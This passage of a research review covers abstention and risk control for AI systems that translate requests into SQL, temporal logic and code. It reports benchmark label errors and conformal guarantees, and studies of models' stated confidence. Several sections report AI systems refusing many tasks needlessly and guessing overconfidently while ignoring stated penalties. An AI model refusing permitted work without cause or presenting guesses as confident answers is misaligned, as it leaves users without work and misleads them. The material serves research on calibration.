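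These figures also depend heavily on how researchers judge whether a query is right. The official check in Song and colleagues' test compares results exactly, so it can reject an answer of 90 when the reference query returns 90.0. Song and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers that failed this check. On one set of 5,119 answers, this raised the share counted as right from 34.6% to 59.9%. Two human raters then reviewed 100 of GPT-4o-mini's decisions. The raters agreed with each other on 93, and GPT-4o-mini matched them on 74% of those.

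### How a wrong query returns the right table

The usual correctness check runs the model's query and a reference query on one database and compares the results. A wrong query passes if both happen to return the same result on that database. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how many male patients tested between 1995 and 1997 had Behçet's disease, an inflammatory disorder, and did not stay in hospital. One query counts examinations and the other counts patients. Both return 2 on the test database because each of the two matching patients had one examination. If either patient had a second one, the first query would return 3.

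Klopfenstein and colleagues wrote a program that searches for a small database on which the two queries differ. Replacing the usual check with this search lowered the measured accuracy of ten systems by 11.3% to 14.2%. But when they examined the differences, they found that the reference query was often wrong. In the example, either query could be right, depending on whether the person asking cares about workload or patients.

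Asking a language model to imagine the separating database is less reliable. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) found that this method wrongly rejected about 32% of correct queries.

### Two checks and two SQL experts

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* measured how much these problems affect a promised error rate. The test used 508 questions about 19 databases and four open models that specialise in SQL. Each model wrote 50 queries per question. The system grouped queries that returned the same result, chose one from the largest group, and used that group's share of the queries as its confidence. Conformal risk control then used half of the questions to set a confidence threshold to keep joint risk within 10%. The researchers measured the risk on the other half and repeated the process with 200 random splits.

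The trials compared two correctness checks. The first used the one database that comes with each set of questions. The second added 24 to 59 specially generated databases for each original one and accepted a query only if it matched the reference on all of them.

Thresholds with about 10% joint risk under the first check had 13.0% to 20.0% under the second, depending on the model. This suggests that the first check is too lenient and that the second corrects the problem. To test this, two SQL experts judged the 1,028 distinct answers that two of the models gave in one run. They had to run each query and did not see the reference query, the confidence or either check's verdict. They agreed on whether the answer was right or wrong in 97.9% of cases.

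| Who judges the returned queries | Joint risk, XiYan-32B | Joint risk, Kwai-32B |
|---|---:|---:|
| The single database that set the threshold | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| The suite of databases | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| Two SQL experts | **20.0%** | **17.2%** |

By the experts' judgement, the risk was about twice the promised 10% on one model and 1.7 times on the other. The suite understated the risk for XiYan-32B and overstated it for Kwai-32B, so a stricter check doesn't necessarily give a safer estimate.

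The suite rejected acceptable answers and accepted wrong ones. The experts judged only about 37% of the answers it rejected to be wrong. Some of the rest answered a question that had two fair readings, and others differed from the reference only on data that a real database would not contain, such as one country name with several codes. Of the answers the suite accepted, the experts judged 17.7% wrong for XiYan-32B and 15.1% for Kwai-32B.

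Testing on more databases can't reveal a mistake that the model's query shares with the reference query. One question is which car saves the most gasoline. The database stores miles per gallon as text, so the reference query sorts the figures alphabetically and returns a Citroën. A query that converts the figures to numbers returns a Mazda and fails the check, while one that repeats the alphabetical sort passes on every database in the suite.

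Such defects are common. An estimated 17.5% of the 508 reference queries are defective, plus or minus about five percentage points. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) found errors in 52.8% of a 498-question sample of BIRD and 62.8% of 121 questions from Spider 2.0-Snow, another widely used test. Their count also includes ambiguous questions. After they corrected 100 BIRD questions, one system's accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh to first among 16 systems.

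Defective labels can also make a confidence score look better than it is. For Kwai-32B, the share of queries in the largest group had an AUROC of 0.85 with labels from the single database, but 0.63 with labels from the experts. For XiYan-32B, the figures were 0.67 and 0.56. The same database was used to group the queries and to grade them, so the score and the labels shared some of the same errors. This is a reason to be cautious about the strong results for comparing programs' behavior, although those results came from other kinds of tests.

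By the experts' judgement, using the suite to group the queries and set the threshold lowered the joint risk, mainly because the system answered fewer questions. The risk was still above 10%, at about 17.6% for XiYan-32B and 12.6% for Kwai-32B.

The expert results cover only two models and one run, and the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. The experts could not settle about 5% of the answers, mostly because the questions were ambiguous. But the researchers tried nine ways of handling the unsettled answers and the experts' disagreements, and each time the single database understated the risk by at least six percentage points.

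### What a promise from automatic labels covers

Conformal risk control worked as designed in this audit. It limited how often the system returned a query that the check would call wrong. The user cares about a different rate:

true joint risk = measured joint risk + wrong queries that the check accepts − right queries that it rejects,

where each term counts returned queries as a share of all requests. More automatic labels make the first term more precise but don't reveal the other two. If a check accepts one wrong query per 100 requests and rejects no right ones, even a million automatic labels can't justify a promise of 0.1%.

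A deployer can estimate the missing terms by asking experts to judge a random sample of returned queries, including those that the check accepted. Reviewing only the rejected queries can make the system look safer than it is. In the audit, an AI model overturned unfair rejections but did not examine accepted answers, and the threshold appeared safer than promised for all four models. Experts judged both kinds of answer for two of the models and found the threshold less safe than promised.

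Deployers can't avoid this work by collecting labels from daily use. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out that no reference query exists for a question a user has just asked.

### One penalty for every mistake

The reliability score is a clear improvement on plain accuracy, but its penalty comes from the benchmark rather than from an estimate of harm. When c is set to the number of questions, the penalty for each mistake grows with the length of the test, although the mistake does no more damage. At the other extreme, *FastOMOP* (2026), which describes a system for querying patient data, uses the score at c = 0 as one of its main measures, so a wrong answer to an answerable question is penalized no more than abstaining.

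The score also depends on how many unanswerable questions the test contains. Refusing everything scores 50% in TrustSQL, 20% in the 2024 contest and 3% in Song and colleagues' test. A correct refusal counts as much as a correct query, and a needless abstention is scored the same whether it delays a report by a minute or a treatment by an hour. Asking a useful question gets no separate credit, and TrustSQL leaves out ambiguous questions.

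The most serious problem is that every wrong query has the same penalty. The winning system of 2024 returned eight wrong queries and, before any penalty, finished 796 points ahead of refusing everything. At c = 10, the eight mistakes subtract 80 points. But if seven of them gave slightly wrong admission counts, worth a penalty of 5 each, and the eighth missed a patient's penicillin allergy, worth 1,000, the penalties would total 1,035 points, and the hospital would have done better to refuse every question. A hospital can't tell from the published scores whether the system made such a mistake, so it would have to read the eight queries.

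## Trials on temporal logic and program code

A wrong query can return the right table by luck, but a program can compare two temporal-logic formulas directly, without any test data. Small errors in formulas are still easy to miss. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, give an instruction that two objects should overlap for ten time units without a break, at some point between time 12 and time 17. The right formula is

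◇[12,17] □[0,10] overlap(y, r).

The numbers after ◇ are the times between which the overlap may begin, and the numbers after □ are the period during which it must hold, counted from that start. A model wrote □[20,30] instead of □[0,10]. Its formula is valid, but the overlap now begins 20 units late, between times 32 and 37.

### Deciding whether to return a formula

Wang and colleagues built a system that returns or withholds each formula but never asks a question. It can be added to any translator because it needs only the instruction and the translator's formulas.

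The system first screens the instruction. It turns the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how far this list is from those of the most similar instructions in a reference set. It then measures the same distance for 50 ordinary instructions. If at most one of the 50 is at least as far away as the new instruction, the system declines to translate the new instruction. This rule should reject no more than 5% of ordinary instructions.

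GPT-5.2 translates the formula back into English, and GPT-5.4 compares the result with the instruction on four points. For the late overlap, GPT-5.4 rated the objects and the spatial relation as right, the timing as wrong, and the fourth point as partly right. That is 2.5 points out of 4, or 62.5% agreement, so the doubt is 0.375.

The system also translates the instruction five times and finds the largest group of equivalent formulas. The share of translations outside this group is a second measure of doubt. For example, it is 0.2 if four of the five agree. The final score is the average of the two measures. If all five translations had put the overlap 20 units late, the score would be about 0.19. Conformal risk control then sets the highest score at which the system may return a formula, given a limit on joint risk.

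### How many formulas it returned

GPT-5.2, with 20 worked examples in its prompt, translated into signal temporal logic and got about 48% of its formulas wrong. A small LLaMA model trained for the task translated into spatial logic, which adds relations such as "inside" and "overlapping", and got about 15% wrong. The combined score did better than either measure alone, with an AUROC of 0.706 for signal temporal logic and 0.920 for spatial logic. With joint risk limited to 10%, the system returned 34.7% of the signal temporal logic formulas and 88.9% of the spatial logic formulas.

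It could have returned about 62% and 95% with a perfect score, and about 21% and 67% by choosing at random. On signal temporal logic, the score therefore achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over chance. If joint risk is at its 10% limit, about 29% of the returned formulas are wrong (10 out of every 34.7).

Agreement among the five samples was, on its own, a poor predictor of correctness. Of the signal temporal logic translations on which all five samples agreed, 37.5% were wrong. These translations all had the same agreement score, so the system had to return all of them or none. Returning them would have produced a wrong formula for about 27% of instructions, which exceeds the 10% limit, so the system returned nothing when it used this measure alone. Back-translation caught some of these errors, but its AUROC among the unanimous translations was only 0.600.

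The third language was linear temporal logic, which has no clock times. GPT-5.2 got between 50% and 65% of these formulas wrong, depending on the difficulty level, and the system returned nothing at the 10% limit. This seems to be because one threshold was set for all three levels together. With a separate threshold for each level, the system returned some formulas on two of them. The level with the fewest conditions had the most errors, and nearly all of those errors were confused operators or wrong groupings.

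These error rates reflect the benchmark as well as the model. A much smaller model that earlier researchers trained for this kind of translation gets only about 2% wrong, which suggests that many of GPT-5.2's errors are departures from the benchmark's conventions. The benchmark also pairs 114 instructions with conflicting formulas, so no system could get all of them right. Because its instructions use placeholders, as in "if at some time (prop_1), never (prop_2)", a translator never has to work out what an expert means by a phrase like "high potassium".

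### When the instructions change

Wang and colleagues also set a threshold on one difficulty level of signal temporal logic and used it on another. They write that joint risk rose in all six combinations, to between 10.9% and 15.1%, and that screening brought four of them back under the 10% limit. Their results table, however, shows four of the six above 10% before screening and one after.

In that last case, the threshold came from the hardest instructions and the test used those of medium difficulty. Screening left the risk at 15.1%, because the new instructions looked much like the reference set. Screening also excluded 39.5% of the easiest instructions when the reference set was of medium difficulty, though many of their translations were correct.

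Two of the three tests in which the difficulty level stayed the same also exceeded the limit, at 12.5% and 13.7%. This may be because each level had a single fixed threshold, while the guarantee holds only on average over many calibration sets.

### Asking about one piece at a time

The most common form of conformal prediction produces a set of candidates that contains the right one with a chosen probability, but it doesn't limit how often a returned answer is wrong. When Wang and colleagues used it to decide which formulas to return, a 5% setting let through about 91 wrong formulas per 150 instructions on one level of linear temporal logic.

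A set of candidates is more useful when someone can choose from it. *Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used conformal prediction to produce such a set for robots that plan with a language model. The robot goes ahead if the set contains only one option and asks a person to choose if it contains several.

Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, apply the idea to translation, and build the formula one piece at a time. One of their examples is "Pick up the red box and place it in storage", for which the formula is

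◇(p_red_box ∧ ◇(storage ∧ pd)),

where "p" stands for picking up and "pd" for putting down. Suppose the system has written "◇(" and needs the next piece. It asks GPT-4o five times. Two answers name the red box, one a red package and one a green bottle, and the fifth breaks the format. The system discards the fifth and treats "package" as another word for "box", so the red box has 75% of the remaining answers and the green bottle 25%.

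The system keeps candidates above a certain frequency. To find that frequency, the researchers used 200 tasks with known formulas and recorded the lowest share of answers that any correct piece received. If only one candidate remains, the system adds it to the formula. If several remain, a second model, DeepSeek-V3, goes through the same procedure, and the system keeps only the candidates that both models support. If several still remain, the user chooses one, or stops the translation if none is correct.

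In the trials, which used ten answers per piece, the second model greatly reduced the number of questions.

| Target success rate | Actual success rate | Tasks with a question to the user | The same, without the second model |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 30% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 36.5% |

Always taking GPT-4o's most frequent answer succeeded 87.4% of the time, so asking a few questions and getting a second opinion removed most of the errors. The figures are rough because each row covers only ten rounds of 20 test tasks, so 99% means one or two failures.

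The guarantee assumes that the user always picks the right candidate. That may be hard, because most of the models' mistakes were misplaced brackets. A user might have to decide where a bracket belongs in a half-finished formula, which requires much of the skill that the intermediary was supposed to replace. (A later section covers how well people check formulas.)

The system was also poor at detecting unfamiliar tasks. Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated it on delivery tasks and then tested it on others, such as relaying messages and greeting people. At the 99% success target, failures rose from under 1% to 15.5%, while the share of tasks with a question rose only from 4% to 6%. In most of the failures, the right piece was missing from at least one model's candidates. A screen like the one in SCP-NL2TL might have caught some of these tasks. The paper counts both stopped translations and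 wrong formulas as failures, so the share of silent errors is unknown.

### Running many versions of a program

*Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeRefuser, a system that decides whether a model should attempt a coding task. The model writes 64 programs and 64 tests, and the system runs the programs on the tests and groups the programs by output. One version refuses the task if no group is large enough, and another refuses if the semantic entropy is too high. The system sets its thresholds with the Learn then Test method.

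Correct programs can behave differently on tests written by a model. For example, if the task is to compute the *n*th Fibonacci number and a test uses a negative *n*, one correct program might stop with an error, another might return 0, and a third might run until it crashes. CodeRefuser therefore drops tests on which too many programs fail, along with a limited number of tests on which the outputs vary most.

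This filter usually helped, but it could be risky for an ambiguous request. For the potassium alert, the programs might give different outputs only for a patient with high results on Monday and Thursday. If the filter dropped that test patient, the remaining outputs would match and hide the ambiguity in the physician's request.

Zhou and colleagues tested CodeRefuser with four open models from 2023 and 2024 on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems from 2021. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and a risk tolerance of 20%, CodeRefuser refused about 30% of MBPP tasks, while a method based on token probabilities had to refuse more than 80% to stay within the same tolerance. But many of CodeRefuser's refusals were unnecessary. For the version based on group size, 49% to 92% of refusals were justified, depending on the model and the problems.

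Thresholds set on MBPP worked about as well on HumanEval for three of the four models, but for Qwen the share of justified refusals fell from 73% to 41%. Both benchmarks contain short, self-contained problems, so the thresholds may transfer less well to a company's own code.

The 20% tolerance is also more lenient than it sounds, because it applies to the chance that three randomly chosen programs are all wrong. If each program has a 58% chance of being wrong, all three will be wrong 19.5% of the time (0.58³), so the task still counts as one the model should attempt. This tolerance may suit a programmer who can try three versions and recognise the one that works, but a physician who gets a single alert rule needs a limit on the chance that this rule is wrong. Choosing a program from the largest group would probably give better odds than choosing at random, but the guarantee doesn't cover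 that choice.

### Limiting the share of failed programs

Jeong and colleagues set a limit on selective risk instead. They labelled programs using *fuzzing*, which runs a program on many automatically varied inputs. For each problem, they fuzzed a known correct solution and recorded at least 600 inputs with their outputs. A new program passes a test if its output matches the correct solution's.

The usual score was the average log-probability of the program's tokens. On APPS, a large set of programming problems from 2021, GPT-4o's failure rate was 43% without abstention. When the system had to keep the failure rate to at most 30% with 90% probability, the rate fell to 22%, but the system returned only 34% of the programs.

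Too few labelled problems can cause as much abstention as a weak model. GPT-4o failed on only about 21% of HumanEval problems, so it already met a 30% budget. But HumanEval has 164 problems, which gave the method too few labels to establish this reliably, so it returned only 16% of the programs on average.

A program could also count as right while failing many tests, since by default it needed to pass only about 65% of them. In one of the paper's examples, players queue for table tennis until somebody wins a set number of games in a row. A program that mishandled some queues still counted as right under a 70% threshold. In a separate check, GPT-4o passed every test on 48.3% of problems and at least 70% of the tests on 57.7%.

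Jeong and colleagues got better coverage with a score that also included some test results. With GPT-3.5 on MBPP, failures fell from 49% to 15% while the system returned 58% of the programs. But the tests came from the known correct solution, which nobody has for a new request.

### The price in coverage

The next table compares how much the systems withheld with the minimum they would have had to withhold for a perfect score. The last column uses the formulas from the section on guarantees.

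| Trial | Model | Wrong without abstaining | Budget | Withheld | Minimum |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Wang and colleagues, spatial logic | LLaMA-3-8B | 15% | 10% joint risk | 11% | 5% |
| Wang and colleagues, signal temporal logic | GPT-5.2 | 48% | 10% joint risk | 65% | 38% |
| Wang and colleagues, linear temporal logic | GPT-5.2 | 55% | 10% joint risk | 100% | 45% |
| Jeong and colleagues, programs | GPT-4o | 43% | 30% selective risk | 66% | 19% |
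| Jeong and colleagues, programs | DeepSeek-R1 | 23% | 20% selective risk | 49% | 4% |
| Jeong and colleagues, programs | DeepSeek-R1 | 23% | 15% selective risk | 92% | 10% |

Most of these systems withheld far more than the minimum. Weak scores explain much of the gap, and statistical caution explains some. Jeong and colleagues reserve five percentage points of each budget for mistakes in the labels, so a 15% budget leaves only 10% for everything else. Their system returned 99.5% of DeepSeek-R1's programs at a 30% budget but only 7.6% at 15%. The best models of late 2026 are stronger than all the models tested here and would probably need to withhold less on the same problems.

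Even the tighter error budgets are much too loose for safety-critical work. Wang and colleagues tried nothing stricter than 5%, or one wrong formula per 20 instructions. On one level of signal temporal logic, the system could meet that limit only by returning no formulas.

The trials also assume that each instruction has one right translation. "If at some time (prop_1), never (prop_2)" could forbid the second event altogether or only after the first, and SCP-NL2TL returned a formula that forbids it altogether. Sundarsingh and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity in an instruction to avoid one region until reaching a street "while delivering" a pass. The delivery could begin at any time or only after the robot reaches the street, and they treated the first reading as correct. In practice, it may be right to ask the user which reading they meant, but these trials give no credit for asking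 a good question.

The researchers also assign no penalty to abstaining. Suppose each abstention carries a penalty of 1 and the fallback is perfect. On signal temporal logic, returning everything leaves 48 errors per 100 instructions, while the system leaves about 10 errors and 65 abstentions. The system is better than returning everything if the penalty for an error is above about 1.7, but above about 3.5 it is better still to return nothing. The useful range is about 1.9 to 4.5 for GPT-4o's programs at the 30% budget, and about 2 to 9 for spatial logic. None of these systems would be worth using for the potassium alert, where the penalty for an error is 50 times that for a question.

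ConformalNL2LTL does better on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones. At the 99% target, it fails on about 0.8 of every 100 familiar tasks and asks questions on about 4. If every failure is a wrong formula and counts as 50 points, while a task with questions or a handed-over task counts as 1, the total is about 42 points, compared with 100 for handing over every task. On unfamiliar tasks, it fails on 15.5 of every 100 and asks questions on 6, which would total about 781 points.

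## Experiments that change the stakes or train models to abstain

Most of the systems in the last two sections applied a threshold from outside the model. It would be simpler to tell the model how bad a mistake is and let it decide when to abstain. The physician who wants a potassium alert could tell the model that a wrong rule does fifty times as much harm as a question. A model that followed Chow's rule would then return an alert rule only if it was more than 98% confident that the rule was correct.

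### Telling a model what a mistake costs

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind SCP-NL2TL) tried this with ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. They gave each model the points scheme from the theory section, with a penalty λ between 0 and 100, and asked for its confidence. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three.

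Raising the penalty for wrong answers hardly changed how often the models abstained or how confident they said they were. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67%. With a penalty of 10, answering is justified only at 91% confidence or higher, so the model should have abstained often. At penalties of 10 or more, its decisions fit its stated confidence and the penalty on only 26% of questions. Also telling the model to use its confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

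The researchers then stopped letting the models decide when to abstain. They calculated a confidence threshold from the penalty and withheld every answer whose stated confidence fell below it. The table shows results for four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties (λ) of 10 or more. Scores are points divided by 1 + λ, so a wrong answer loses between 0.91 and 0.99.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score when the model decides | Score with the outside threshold |
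|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning version | 94% | −0.79 | −0.37 |
| Always abstaining | | 0 | 0 |

The outside threshold raised all ten models' scores, but none reached zero, the score for never answering, largely because the models were overconfident. Qwen3-Next was right on roughly one question in eight, and many of its wrong answers passed the threshold. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero, probably because its confidence was so low that the code withheld nearly all its answers. The gains on this test therefore come mostly from answering less, and they aren't evidence that stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well. On GPQA Diamond, where the models knew more, the threshold raised GPT-5-mini's score from 0.25 to 0.32, averaged over all penalties.

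### How a model can use its confidence and ignore the cost

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer it chose. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and advised the model that it was better to be "safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round predicted when it would abstain much better than question difficulty did, and it behaved roughly as if it abstained when its confidence was below 77%.

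To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They averaged this activity separately over 25 questions on which the model was confident and 25 on which it wasn't, then subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference to the model's activity on new questions cut abstention to 7%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers chose the 50 questions by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of abstaining. The intervention may therefore have acted partly on the tendency to abstain itself.

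Even so, the two papers are compatible. To respond properly to a penalty, a model has to estimate its chance of being right, convert the penalty into a threshold, and compare the two. A model with a fixed threshold of 77% answers when its confidence is above that level and abstains otherwise, so its confidence drives its decisions. But it abstains just as often when the penalty is 1 as when it is 100, although the threshold should be 50% in the first case and 99% in the second.

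Kumaran and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the prompt stated the threshold, so the models did not have to work it out from a penalty. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, though not very accurately. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the stated threshold was only 46%. Gemma barely reacted to the instruction that worked for GPT-4o, and the researchers tried 20 rewordings to find one that it followed well.

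Small models can fail even when they are given the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training. One version of the prompt stated the threshold, and another added an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained on average.

| Prompt | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
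|---|---:|---:|---:|
| States the threshold | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Also offers "I abstain" as a reply | 93% | 91% | 92% |

One line of formatting advice had a very large effect on abstention, while the stated threshold had almost none. A deployer who saw abstention rise from 20% to 91% might think the model had understood the stakes. They can check by changing the threshold and seeing whether the abstention rate changes with it.

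The paper also tested the comparison alone by giving each model its own answer, the probability that the answer was right, and the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46. But when it had to judge its own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention rate by only 3.4 percentage points.

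### Results for stronger models

Nobody seems to have repeated the penalty experiment on the strongest models of late 2026. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of leading models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 factual questions and stated how much credit abstaining would earn. All four models abstained more as that credit rose.

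Stating the scoring rule also improved their scores. With a penalty of 1 for a mistake, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the prompt didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when the prompt stated an equivalent rule. Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22, and Gemini 3 Pro only from 0.43 to 0.46. So these models respond to stakes, but not enough, since at penalties of 3 and 9 all four would have scored higher by never answering.

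In practice, the prompt usually doesn't state a penalty, so the model has to judge how much an error would matter. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 15,000 questions, half of which a model should decline to answer. Language models compared the questions in groups of four and picked those where an error would do the most and the least harm. The researchers turned these choices into a harm rating for each question. A system's final score runs from 0, the worst possible, to 1, the best.

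Adding a general hint about refusing raised the scores of all four models tested, by 0.07 to 0.13. Adding an instruction to assess the risk of each question before answering raised the score by 0.14 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 0.10 for MiMo V2.5, but by only about 0.01 for GPT-5.6 Luna and less than that for Qwen3.7 Plus.

More capable models didn't reliably do better. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 62% for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. But GPT-5.6 Sol declined only 62% of the questions it should have, compared with Gemini's 92%. Gemini scored higher overall, 0.82 to 0.73. This ranking depends partly on the penalty for a needless refusal, which the researchers set fairly low. A higher penalty favours models that answer more.

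### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most well-known tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. Developers use such tests to choose between models and training methods, so they can end up with a product that tends to guess.

The researchers showed that ranking models by accuracy can discourage a useful safeguard. The model answered each question twice, and the system abstained if the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this reduced accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28 when wrong answers carried a penalty of 1. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty, even zero, where the system chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. This is their main argument for the stated confidence targets they proposed in *Why Language Models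 Hallucinate*.

Better grading wouldn't remove every cause of error. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a model trained to predict text will get arbitrary facts wrong at a rate at least close to the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. A hospital's own cutoff for "high" potassium is a similar fact. If it never appeared in the training data, the model can't derive it from medical knowledge and has to look it up or ask.

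Training models to reason at length may make them more likely to guess. In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues published AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that models should decline to answer, including some with missing information or false premises. They concluded that reasoning models fail on these questions. Lei and colleagues took half of their questions from AbstentionBench and tested four newer models with reasoning off and on.

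| Model | Answerable questions right, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Other questions declined, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (highest setting tested) | 61% | 77% | 79% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58% | 76% | 86% | 68% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 68% | 75% | 85% | 76% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60% | 74% | 82% | 58% |

Reasoning made every model better at answering answerable questions but worse at declining unanswerable ones. The study counts asking for clarification as declining, so these failures include cases where the model should have asked. An intermediary that reasons at length may write better queries but also be more likely to invent a missing cutoff.

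### Training models to state their confidence

Developers can reward models for accurate confidence as well as right answers. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had models state a confidence q after reasoning. They started with the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracted a Brier penalty, the squared difference between q and that reward. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², which is the reward derived in the theory section by averaging over thresholds.

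Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 100% confidence, its average reward is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. If it states 60%, its average reward is 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36. The ordinary reward would average 0.60 in both cases, giving no incentive to report uncertainty. A model that accurately states its chance p of being right receives p² on average, so it still does best by giving its most likely answer. Damani and colleagues report that this training improved both accuracy and calibration, whereas ordinary training often made calibration worse.

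Confidence training can also go wrong. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* used a different method to train a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, to state confidence that matched estimates of its own accuracy. In two of three runs, the model learned to state 29% confidence for about 99% of its answers. On average, this was much closer to its actual accuracy than its earlier near-certainty, but it was useless for deciding which answers to withhold. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, though the paper reports only one run on that model.

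### Training models to abstain

Training can also reward abstention directly. TruthRL, for example, gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and usually 0 for abstaining. A model trained this way makes fewer errors, but the gain could come from better answers as well as from better decisions about what to withhold. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects by setting every method to answer the same share of questions as TruthRL. The experiments used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

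| Method | Average error rate among answers |
|---|---:|
| Original model with an outside threshold | 31.5% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% |
| Model trained only for accuracy, with an outside threshold | 26.0% |

Here the outside threshold used a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether the answer is right. TruthRL clearly beat the original model, but training for accuracy alone did slightly better, which suggests that most of TruthRL's advantage came from answering better. TruthRL was no better than a simple outside method at choosing which answers to withhold. About 84% of the questions on which it abstained were ones the original model got wrong, compared with 85% of those chosen by an outside threshold on semantic entropy.

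How often TruthRL abstained was also hard to adjust. The researchers retrained it with rewards of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 for abstaining. With these rewards, a model should answer when it is more than 75%, 50% or 25% sure, so its coverage should change a lot. But in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, coverage varied by less than five percentage points. In one of them, it was 72.7%, 72.7% and 73.9%.

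*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points to a possible reason. During training, the model writes eight responses to a question, and the method reinforces those that score better than the others. If the required confidence is 60%, a right answer scores 0.4 and a wrong one −0.6. At 90%, they score 0.1 and −0.9. The difference between a right and a wrong answer is 1 in both cases, so if all eight responses are answers, the model learns nothing about the threshold. It learns about the threshold only when some of the eight are abstentions, which are rare if the model habitually answers.

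That paper compared four versions of this training with a *selector*, a separately trained copy of the model that only judges whether an answer is right. The answering model was Qwen3-14B, and the tests used thresholds of 65% and 85%, which had not appeared in training. On 2,000 trivia questions, a filter based on the original model's own judgement of its answers left 20% of questions answered, and 23% of those answers were wrong. The selector left 31% answered, with 14.5% of those answers wrong. The four trained models answered between 28% and 46% of questions, and 22% to 31% of their answers were wrong. Results varied too much between runs to show which version was best.

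The selector's advantage didn't fully carry over to new questions. On a second set, drawn from Google searches, 43% of the answers it released were wrong, and it scored lower on average than always abstaining would have. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a threshold calibrated on one kind of request can fail on another.

### A threshold inside the model or outside it

The best argument for leaving the decision to abstain to the model is that it can read the context. A physician may ask for patients with "two consecutive high results" for a chart in a lecture or for an emergency alert. Both requests are ambiguous in the same way, but an error in the alert is far worse. Unlike code with a single fixed threshold, a model that has read the whole conversation can tell them apart. It can also ask before it spends time writing a query. In work by Mohamadi and colleagues, cited in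 *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, models trained for one particular penalty beat an outside threshold when penalties were high.

The experiments so far give little reason to trust a model to decide when to abstain, because it may respond to the wording of the prompt and ignore the stakes. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* trained OLMo 3 7B to abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, although a lower threshold should have made it answer more. At 75%, it answered 1%, but adding the request "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that to more than 93%. A second version, trained on four thresholds, did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same request made it answer 93% of questions too.

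A hospital can read, test and change an outside threshold without retraining the model. Making the threshold stricter never increases coverage, and the statistical guarantees described earlier can apply to it. But it needs labelled examples that resemble future requests. When *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* calibrated a threshold on trivia questions and applied it to questions about less well-known facts, the threshold did worse at 75% than always abstaining. An outside threshold also needs a score for each translation, which usually means an extra step after the model has finished.

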